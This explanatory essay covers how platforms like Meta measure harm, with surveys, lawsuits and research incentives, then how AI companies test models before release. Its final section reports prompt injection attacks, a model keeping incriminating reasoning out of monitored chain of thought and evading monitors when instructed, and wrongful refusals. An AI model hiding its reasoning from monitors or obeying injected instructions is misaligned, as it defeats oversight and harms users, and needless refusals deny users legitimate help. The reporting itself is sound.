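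Platforms have a good reason to write rules that cover only some of the harm users experience. Béjar ran Facebook's Protect & Care group until 2015. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the problems users reported in those years involved no rule violation. In half of the cases that teenagers called their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A party photograph can hurt a friend who wasn't invited, but a rule against it would ban party photographs in general. Béjar opposes censorship and wanted Instagram to help people in other ways, such as a private note telling the author that a comment had hurt someone.

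Researchers who have studied platforms' policies criticise the idea of harm behind the rules more than the rules' precision. In *Safe from "harm"*, DeCook, Cotter and colleagues (2022) analysed policy documents from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and found that the platforms' definitions focused on spectacular physical violence and missed other forms of harm. The platforms also treated harm as something that badly behaved users do, so they tried to correct users' behaviour and left alone the design features that made the harm possible.

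In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Safety for Whom?*, Rosalie Gillett, Zahra Stardust and Jean Burgess write that platforms draw on outside controversies and "media panics" to "selectively construct matters of concern" when choosing which harms to address. They say the platforms then propose solutions that justify spending more on automated surveillance and identity checks.

A company that acts only after a controversy looks as if it is managing liability, though it may have first learned of a real danger from a newspaper. Both studies examine how platforms describe and present safety, so they cannot show how moderators handled particular cases. The complaint about design has become more important since then because plaintiffs now use a similar argument to get around Section 230.

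### Prevalence

A count of removed posts is a poor guide to what users see. If a platform removes twice as many posts as it did last year, people may have posted more violations, or the software may have become better at finding them. Prevalence avoids this problem by starting from what appeared on people's screens:

prevalence = sampled views of violating content ÷ all sampled views

*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), a paper by Pinterest staff, also defines prevalence as the fraction of impressions that fall into a given category. A post therefore counts once each time someone sees it, and not at all if the platform deletes it before anyone does.

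Violations are rare, so they are hard to sample. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains five violations on average, but by chance it could easily contain two or eight. Platforms can get a steadier estimate from the same number of labels if they use software to score content for risk and sample the risky items more often. They then correct for the uneven sampling by giving a view that was ten times as likely to be sampled a tenth of the weight. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes this approach, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the risk scores are poor. Pinterest uses language models to label the sampled items, with prompts that experts have validated.

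If 0.05% of views are of violating content, a user who sees 300 items a day, or 2,100 a week, would see about one violation a week on average (2,100 × 0.0005 = 1.05). If every view carries the same risk, the chance of seeing none in a week is 0.9995²¹⁰⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of such users would see at least one.

In practice the risk is probably uneven, because recommendation software tends to show people more of whatever they have already watched. A million of these users would see about 1.05 million violations a week between them, and those views could fall in very different ways:

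| How the violating views are spread | Users who see at least one in a week | Average for each of those users |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all users | 650,000 | 1.6 |
| Among 10% of users | 100,000 | 10.5 |
| Among 1% of users | 10,000 | 105 |

Prevalence is 0.05% in every row. In the last row, 99% of users see no violations, while the other 10,000 each see 15 a day. If those 10,000 were teenagers whom the software was showing posts about self-harm, the published figure would be the same as if every user had seen one piece of spam.

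The formula also weights every view equally, so a nasty joke that a thousand strangers scroll past counts a thousand times as much as a threat that only its target reads. A threat sent in a private message generally does not count at all, because platforms draw their samples from feeds and other shared spaces.

The figure also depends on how the company defines a violation. In January 2025, for example, Meta began allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Views of those posts stopped counting as violations, although the people they targeted were no better off.

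### What platforms publish

Facebook published its first prevalence estimates in 2018, and Meta now reports a separate figure for each type of violation. For the first quarter of 2025, it put bullying and harassment at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook. For some of the rarest categories, such as terrorism, Meta has found so few violations in its samples that it gives only an upper limit, often 0.05%. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate and estimated it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because each applies its own rules and YouTube combines most of its categories into one number.

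The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to publish how many orders they received from authorities, how many notices they received about illegal content, what they removed or restricted on their own initiative, how users' complaints turned out, and how often their automated tools made mistakes. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and state how many moderators they have for each official language. Reports due from early 2026 onward follow a common template, which makes them easier to compare. Online platforms must also explain each restriction to the user it affects and send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to a public database. Small companies are exempt from most of these requirements.

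The law helps users whose posts a platform removes by mistake, because they get a reason and a right to complain. It is less useful for finding neglected harm. Almost every number it requires is a count of something the platform or a complainant did, and none is an estimate of how common harm is, so a message that nobody reported is not counted. The largest platforms must also assess wider risks every year, including risks to children and to users' mental wellbeing, and pay for an independent audit. They must therefore look beyond their own rules, but they choose most of the measurements themselves.

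### Asking users what happened to them

In the summer of 2021 Instagram tried another method, a survey based on its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). About 238,000 users responded, according to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*. Instagram (2024), a set of internal slides from a lawsuit in New Mexico, describes the survey's design. Meta already had a survey called TRIPS, which focused on experiences that broke its rules. The researchers wanted to include bad experiences with other causes and to track them every half-year.

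They chose users at random and wrote questions about 22 problems, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to too many ads and an app that kept crashing. To keep the survey short, they asked each person about five of the 22, also chosen at random. People could answer yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, or no. People who reported recent problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including where on Instagram it happened, whether they knew the person responsible, and whether they felt supported.

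Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, compared with 11.9% of users of all ages, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online abuse. Across all ages, 68.6% of those who reported advances said they had happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said they did not know the sender. Prevalence therefore could not have measured most of this harm, however carefully Meta sampled.

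Béjar had first given Zuckerberg a figure of 24.4% for the youngest group. According to his notes, that was a percentage of only the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all those surveyed, as it should have been. The slides show that 54.1% of 13-to-15-year-olds had reported at least one, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13.2%, which supports the correction.

The survey could also test whether Instagram's safety work was succeeding, which prevalence alone cannot do. The researchers compared ordinary users with a "holdout" group who had not received the changes Instagram made in the first half of 2021. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more likely to report privacy worries. The slides mention no significant improvement in bullying or unwanted advances, but the researchers asked only ordinary users some of the questions,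 so they could not compare the groups on every problem.

### Béjar's argument

Béjar returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019, after his daughter and her friends began receiving sexual advances there. He testified that once Meta sets a target for a number, that number influences priorities, staffing and employees' incentives. Because prevalence counted only rule-breaking content, it drew the company's attention away from most of what distressed its users. He says that before 2015 his team judged its support tools by asking users whether they had got the help they needed, but that almost all of that work was gone when he returned.

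If he is right, this is evidence that Meta drifted from a measure based on the person harmed to one based on its own rules. But Meta never entirely stopped asking users. TRIPS ran throughout the period, and an internal Facebook presentation drew on a 2018 study in which users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules. On this evidence, the change was in which number managers worked towards and which one the public saw.

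In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar also wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in a week, that 1% of those reported it, and that Instagram took down the content in 2% of the reported cases. For every million users, this means 510,000 with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and 102 removals. The 51% probably overstates the harm, because it matches the BEEF figure for people who said they had any of five problems, including crashes and too many ads. That is less likely to explain the low rate of reporting, which means a platform that waits for reports will miss most of what happens to its users.

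According to the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), he thought Meta's definitions were wrong partly because its prevalence figures were so much smaller than the survey's percentages. The gap alone doesn't show this, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey gives a share of people over a week. In the worked example, 0.05% of views was enough to reach 65% of users. Better evidence that the definitions were too narrow is that most of the problems users reported broke no rule, and most of the unwanted advances arrived in private messages.

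### Meta's reply

Meta denies that it chose one method over the other. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* that it was "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and that the company acted on both. Meta says surveys led it to warn people who are about to post an offensive comment and to tell authors anonymously that a post may have hurt someone. In an Instagram experiment that followed the BEEF results, users who were told that their comment or post had upset people often deleted it themselves, which supports this approach.

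The company also questions what the survey measured. Stone said that it covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. In a 2025 deposition, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report on another BEEF result.

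Self-reports have weaknesses, because people misremember dates and those who have had a bad week may be keener to answer. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey and gave their age, so the figures for teenagers leave out anyone who did not. To deal with the problem of dates, the researchers copied the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago" from TRIPS, whose designers had included it so that people would not report older experiences as if they had happened in the past week. The missing definition matters less than Stone implied, because the recipient is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted. Even if the true figure were half as high, about one young teenager in 15 would have received one in a single week.

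Mosseri's point about privacy is stronger. He said that most of the explicit images came through private messages and that "a lot of people don't want us reading their messages". This explains why Meta cannot sample messages as it samples posts, but it also supports using surveys, since a company can ask people about their messages without reading them.

Meta later stopped running BEEF, though it told CNN that it still ran many other user surveys, according to KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*. Mosseri said in his deposition that the company does not generally share the results. The unwanted advances were an unusual kind of neglected harm, because Meta had counted them once but left them out of its published safety figures.

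In August 2026, Béjar testified for four states suing Meta that, even internally, Instagram had "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking suspected users under 13, who are too young to hold an account. He said his own research had found tens of thousands of them, according to Ortutay's *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026). Meta rejects the states' claims. Five months earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

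### Who should run the survey

Béjar wants regulators to make platforms survey teenagers and publish the results every quarter, perhaps alongside their financial results. He also wants companies penalized if fewer than 90% of teenagers say that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps.

Those penalties, like the bonuses at BP's Texas City refinery, could lead companies to improve a number without improving protection. A platform would have a reason to word the questions gently or send them when users are content.

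An outside survey would be harder to influence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the communication researcher Jeff Hancock disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but they are building such a survey together. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes a regular survey of American teenagers' experiences on each platform, modelled partly on BEEF. It compares the survey to the crash data from which researchers in the mid-20th century learned that car design, as well as bad driving, was injuring people. The survey will still depend on self-reports, so it will not satisfy Mosseri. But users of every platform will answer the same questions, whereas a company's own prevalence figure covers only its own platforms.

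## What happens when a company's own research finds harm

A company that studies whether its product hurts people may find a problem it can fix, but the study can also be used against it in court, because each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. A report in which employees describe a danger shows that the company knew about it, which often increases what the company has to pay. Some claims require proof of that knowledge. New Mexico's public nuisance statute, for example, applies only to someone who causes the harm "knowingly".

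A manager who receives such a report can change the product, narrow the next study to avoid the awkward question, or stop studying the subject. The manager can also route the research through the company's lawyers, because courts usually protect confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. All of these may lower the company's legal risk, but only changing the product protects users.

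### When not knowing is cheaper

The fault in the earlier example would do $10 million of harm and cost $4 million to fix. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault exists, and a study would show whether it does. Victims could recover 20% of their losses without a study, or 60% if a study proved that the company knew about the fault.

If the company does no study, it has a 50% chance of paying $2 million, an average of $1 million. If it does the study and finds the fault, it pays $4 million to fix it, because leaving it in place would cost $6 million. It has a 50% chance of having to do this, so it pays an average of $2 million. The study prevents an average of $5 million of harm, but it leaves the company $1 million worse off, before it pays the researchers.

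The result reverses if victims can recover 60% whether or not the company knew. The company's average cost is then $3 million without the study and $2 million with it. So the threat of lawsuits encourages research when payment depends on the harm done, and can discourage it when payment depends on what the company knew. Real companies also have other reasons to do research, such as the chance of showing that their product is harmless.

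### What Meta's staff found

Meta is a well-documented case because several governments have obtained its internal documents while suing it over children's safety. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on some of them in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (August 6, 2026). In the table, "groomers" are adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse them, and People You May Know is a feature that suggests contacts.

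| Date | Internal source | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Report that witnesses described at trial | Autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Document on inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram | 26% of the people recommended to groomers were teenagers |
| October 2020 | Employee's message in a chat | People You May Know was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
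| August 2022 | Presentation, "Late Night Use" | 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it when most people would be asleep |
| June 2023 | Presentation, "Youth Well-being" | The youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives |

These findings vary in strength. The 80% figure comes from one employee's message, and the judge did not explain how it was calculated. The 26% figure would be more informative if compared with the share of teenagers among the people recommended to ordinary adults. But Meta's tests in June 2019 showed how the problem arose. A user who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers on the page where Instagram suggests new posts.

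The 18.3% counts behaviour, not diagnoses, so it is not a rate of addiction. Lee (2026) reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that Meta's executives acknowledged "problematic use" at trial, though the company did not accept that social media addiction exists. The judge cited the presentation as a defence exhibit, so such research can also help a company by showing that it was looking into the problem.

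In its published prevalence reports, Meta neglected the harm of recommending children's accounts to groomers. The judge found that the reports did not adequately tell the public about the risks to young users and were hard to find. He relied partly on an expert who testified that the reports measured Meta's ability to detect problems. That description is a little unfair to the prevalence figures, which Meta estimates from samples of what users see. But no sample of posts would show which children's accounts Meta's software had suggested to which adults.

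Biedscheid credited Meta with significant improvements to teenagers' protection during the lawsuit, which the state filed in December 2023. This suggests that the lawsuit moved the company to act in ways that its own research had not, though it does not prove that Meta ignored the 2019 findings until then.

### Lawyers' advice to researchers

Washington, D.C., sued Meta in October 2023 and later received four documents in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta demanded the documents back, claiming they were confidential legal communications. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of October 23, 2025.

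The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign studies of harm to teenagers' mental health. The last is about legal advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw. If that advice led the researchers to trim their slides, the executives who could fix the problem learned less about it.

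Courts do not protect legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and Williams applied this exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal system. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done so.

Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That denial covers destroying findings, but not blocking a study before it produces any.

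In January 2026, however, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's ruling in place on July 16, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Case Updates*). That test is hard to meet, so the decision does not show that the appeal judges would have ruled as she did.

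The Chamber and other business groups had asked the court to reverse Williams's order. They have a serious argument, which she explains in the order. Clients who can speak to their lawyers in confidence are more likely to admit what they have done or plan to do, and a good lawyer can then talk them out of breaking the law. If companies fear that a court will read those conversations, some may not ask for legal advice about alarming research.

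However, lawyers also advise companies on what to write down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of that advice is harmless, since a careless email can make a responsible company look guilty. But the same caution can stop an engineer from recording a danger clearly enough for anyone to act on it.

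### The study that Meta stopped

Court filings in lawsuits against Meta contain a more disputed example. In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring their own lives against other people's). According to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), the plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

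Some staff disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs also say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

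Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study's method was flawed. In remarks quoted by LegalReader, he said it was a pilot designed to find out whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that it ended because they could not. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they already believe it makes them unhappy, they may report feeling better whatever its real effect.

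Other experiments that ask people to give up social media share this weakness. It makes the result uncertain but not worthless. A company that wanted the answer could have tried another design, such as comparing people's moods with what they had expected to feel. Meta's statement to Congress is harder to judge. A pilot study of people who left Facebook would not by itself have measured harm to teenage girls, so the statement could have been literally true while leaving out evidence that Congress would have wanted.

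The plaintiffs chose which messages to quote, and the trial courts have not yet weighed them. If the plaintiffs' account is right, Meta was probably protecting its reputation more than preparing for any particular lawsuit, so the pressure to stop research can begin long before anyone sues.

### The New Mexico case over children

New Mexico avoided a direct dispute over users' posts by suing Meta over its own design choices and public statements (New Mexico Legislature, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). State investigators had posed as children on accounts they opened and recorded the sexual approaches they received.

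A jury decided the first part of the case on March 24, 2026, under the state's consumer protection law. It considered statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis. The state also gave jurors a checklist of what it said Meta had failed to disclose, including its difficulty in keeping out children under 13 and the amount of content about teenage suicide, Lee reported. Meta's lawyers replied that the company did disclose risks, and that it invested in safety because doing so was both right and "good for business".

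The jury's instructions tied the penalty to what users knew. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them, or would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). The count of violations could include a teenager whom nobody approached and might leave out a victim who would have joined Instagram anyway.

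Biedscheid decided the second part without a jury. He found that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community, because the effects on children reached schools, hospitals and the police. Meta's experts said that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes mental illness. The judge preferred the state's experts, one of whom estimated that 21% of the New Mexico children with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's platforms, and the expert could adjust only for the other influences that a state survey had recorded.

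The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million will pay for treatment. State experts had proposed a 15-year plan. He limited it to five years and reduced the amount to allow for other companies' share of the harm. He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, which include these:

- Meta may not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to, or let those adults message them.
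- They may use Facebook and Instagram for no more than 90 hours a month in total, about three hours a day.
- Meta may not send them most notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours.
- Meta must hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it.

The ban on recommending children's accounts to strangers addresses the danger that Meta had identified in its own tests seven years earlier. Meta proposed much of the rest. Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, endless scroll or Meta's content recommendations, although he agreed that they contributed to compulsive use. He reasoned that restricting one company would mostly help its competitors, and that rules on how Meta presents posts could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

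The two awards came to $942 million. That was about six days of Meta's profit, which was about $60 billion in 2025, and the company's shares hardly moved, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

### The Los Angeles verdict and the privacy case

A Los Angeles jury considered harm to one young user. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, called Instagram and YouTube "digital casinos" for children. Meta and YouTube pointed to her difficult upbringing and denied that social media was clinically addictive, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and failed to warn users, according to Law Commentary's *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*.

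New Mexico won its larger award in a separate lawsuit, filed in 2021 after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. It multiplied the statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen them to get 43,899,720 violations, about 21 for every resident. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to more than $219 billion (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion and added interest of 15% a year. One year's interest would exceed the $3.45 billion that Meta had called the most it should pay.

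The 26 statements date from 2010 to 2021 and cover data practices, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* also lists hate speech and misinformation, along with Facebook's investigation of outside app developers. Neither source gives the number of statements on each subject, so it is unclear how much of the penalty relates to enforcement. The statements on hate speech and enforcement come closest to safety, but the case was mainly about privacy.

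However, Schuettler (2026) wrote in an early Associated Press report, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, that the state had failed to prove false claims about removing harmful content. The accounts may be partly compatible, because a claim about removing content could have been one of the three statements the jury rejected.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the penalty calculation involved a lot of double counting, and asked how many times one company could dupe the same person. Meta says New Mexico did not prove that the company had misled anyone. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law noted that the size of the penalty alone would not be grounds to overturn it, since state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

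Meta is contesting all these decisions:

| Decision | Outcome | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, children, jury, March 2026 | $375 million | Said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, children, judge, August 2026 | $567 million and product changes | Said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young user | Meta and Google negligent | Told the trial judge that Section 230 defeats the verdict |
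| New Mexico, privacy, October 2026 | $25 billion | Said it expected to win on appeal |

### Whether the verdicts reward prevention

The $375 million and $25 billion penalties punish Meta for misleading users. A company can avoid such penalties either by making its product as safe as it claims or by claiming less. Inserra (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts in *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* that platforms will promise less and remove more posts. Removing more posts could protect some people but would also silence lawful speech, and vaguer promises would give users less to hold a platform to.

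Saying less would not have protected Meta from the March verdict, because the state also accused it of hiding what it knew. This part of the verdict could discourage research because, as in the worked example, a study creates liability by giving the company findings it can be accused of hiding.

The August judgment depended less on what Meta knew, because Biedscheid found against the company under both the state's nuisance statute, which requires knowledge, and the older judge-made law of nuisance, which does not. He based the size of the fund on the cost of prevention and treatment, which a company's own research does not increase. A company that expects to pay for treatment has a reason to find out early what is making its users ill. Negligence law can also penalize ignorance to some extent, since courts can ask what a careful company should have known.

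Meta's documents helped New Mexico win. If Meta had avoided the research, the state would still have had a case, because it also had its investigators' accounts, health surveys, and testimony from doctors and school staff. But those sources could not have shown that a particular feature was responsible for most of the bad connections between adults and children. Engineers need that kind of evidence to decide what to change, and it is probably also the evidence a cautious lawyer would most like to avoid.

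The four documents in the Washington case are evidence that litigation can restrict research, but they concern only one company. Meta's research did not stop, since staff produced the "Youth Well-being" presentation in June 2023, while the lawsuits were under way. It is unclear how many studies its researchers decided not to propose.

### Making research harder to avoid

Outside researchers could reduce the advantage of not knowing, because a company gains less by not studying a danger that a university will study anyway. The company's own researchers can at least find the problem first. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep open its existing programmes for sharing data with researchers. He also took away its power to choose which researchers take part, leaving university oversight boards to decide who is qualified and which research has merit.

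The order does not require Meta to run studies or publish its internal ones. Researchers with access only to posts could not have discovered whom Instagram recommended to groomers. They would need records of recommendations, or permission to run tests like Meta's, and both raise privacy problems when the users are children.

Mandatory reporting would help with dangers that a company has already found. Peloton's $19 million penalty for reporting its treadmill injuries late shows that such a duty can make delay expensive. But on its own, a duty to report gives a company another reason not to look for dangers. It works better alongside a duty to investigate, such as the European Union's requirement that the largest platforms assess their risks every year.

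Sending many reports of suspected child abuse material can make a company look diligent while slowing down the people who rescue children. Meta sends its reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, which passes them to the police. Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of them required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material first. The judge ordered Meta to have a person review reports of new abuse material involving New Mexico users.

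He also ordered Meta to report its rate of detecting new abuse material, and to raise that rate by at least 5% over five years. Meta will measure its own starting point, so it could meet the target more easily by reporting a low one. New Mexico had asked for an independent monitor, but the judge refused because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. Without a monitor, the state will have to check Meta's figures itself or find someone else to do it.

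Lawmakers could also protect research by limiting how plaintiffs may use a study that a company reports promptly. In the worked example, this would keep victims' recovery at 20% after the study, so the study would no longer increase the company's liability. But the company would also have no financial reason to make the $4 million fix, and the fault would remain. So the protection would have to end if the company failed to act on what it found.

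## How AI companies decide a model is safe to release

AI companies publish much of the kind of research that Meta kept private. When OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) releases a new model, it also publishes a system card, a document reporting the safety tests it ran.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both companies have since released newer models. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos.

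### What the companies count

The oldest kind of test checks whether a model refuses forbidden requests. OpenAI gives the model difficult conversations based on real ones and measures the share of responses that its policies allow. Because it picks cases that earlier models handled badly, OpenAI warns that the score doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers in ordinary use. Platforms do try to estimate how common harmful content is in ordinary use when they calculate prevalence, but both measures are based on the company's own rules.

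Some of these tests come close to measuring danger to people. One set checks whether the model notices that a user may be planning suicide or violence when no single message shows it but the whole conversation does. Another covers risks to users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI also tests for hateful replies to uploaded pictures. These can hurt people too, but many would mainly embarrass the company if a user posted a screenshot.

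OpenAI also counts wrongful refusals and reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. Unlike an advertiser that over-blocks, a chatbot company loses customers if its product refuses reasonable questions, so it has a commercial reason to reduce these refusals.

Other tests involve attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will obey them instead of its user. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one.

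Bias is harder to reduce to one number. In a method Anthropic published in 2025, testers ask the model for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and compare the quality of the answers. In a method OpenAI described in 2024, testers change only the user's name, which may suggest a sex or an ethnic group, and look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. The name test is more directly about harm to people, since a stereotype can affect the career advice someone gets. Political slant also matters to the public, but it is the kind of bias most likely to get the company into trouble with politicians.

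Both companies test for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as ignoring restrictions or deceiving the user. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If the flags depend on that reasoning, Astra may have been flagged less partly because it was harder to catch. Incident reports at Texas City had a similar weakness, because frightened staff reported less. OpenAI says Astra evaded its monitors mostly in tests that told it to try, and that it also behaved better in other tests.

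The last group of tests measures how much a model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. A high score therefore means greater risk.

| Test | What the company counts | What a bad result leads to | Whose losses it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | Responses to hard prompts that company policy allows | The company judges whether the model meets its standard | People, if the answer could help cause injury; the company, if it is only offensive |
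| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests refused | The company judges | Users, and the company that may lose them |
| Bias | Unequal answers to matched requests | The company judges | People, for stereotypes; mostly the company, for political slant |
| Misbehaviour by the model | Broken restrictions, deception, flagged tasks | At OpenAI, can block use by staff | People and business customers |
| Help with mass harm | Performance on tasks in biology, hacking and AI research | Extra safeguards before release or internal use | People |

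### What stops a release

If a model gets the most alarming result on the mass-harm tests, the company must add safeguards, but it may still be able to release the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its main categories of danger. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

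At that level, the framework requires safeguards even before OpenAI's staff use the model. The company encrypted copies of Astra, set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, and paused work that did not comply. It also introduced "blocking" tests of the model's behaviour, though its overview does not give the score at which a model fails. Before the launch, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get access to the most advanced hacking abilities first, and it then released Astra to the public.

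Company executives make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic's policy that year gave the decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. Governments can also intervene. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the request of the US government.

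Interpreting the results of Anthropic's biological tests still takes considerable judgement. In an exercise for Mythos 5.2, expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 in the estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of its two biological thresholds.

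In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with that conclusion but asked what number would have changed it. He describes the process this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks it usually leads to good decisions. But unless a company sets a number in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it weighed the evidence carefully or chose the conclusion that suited it.

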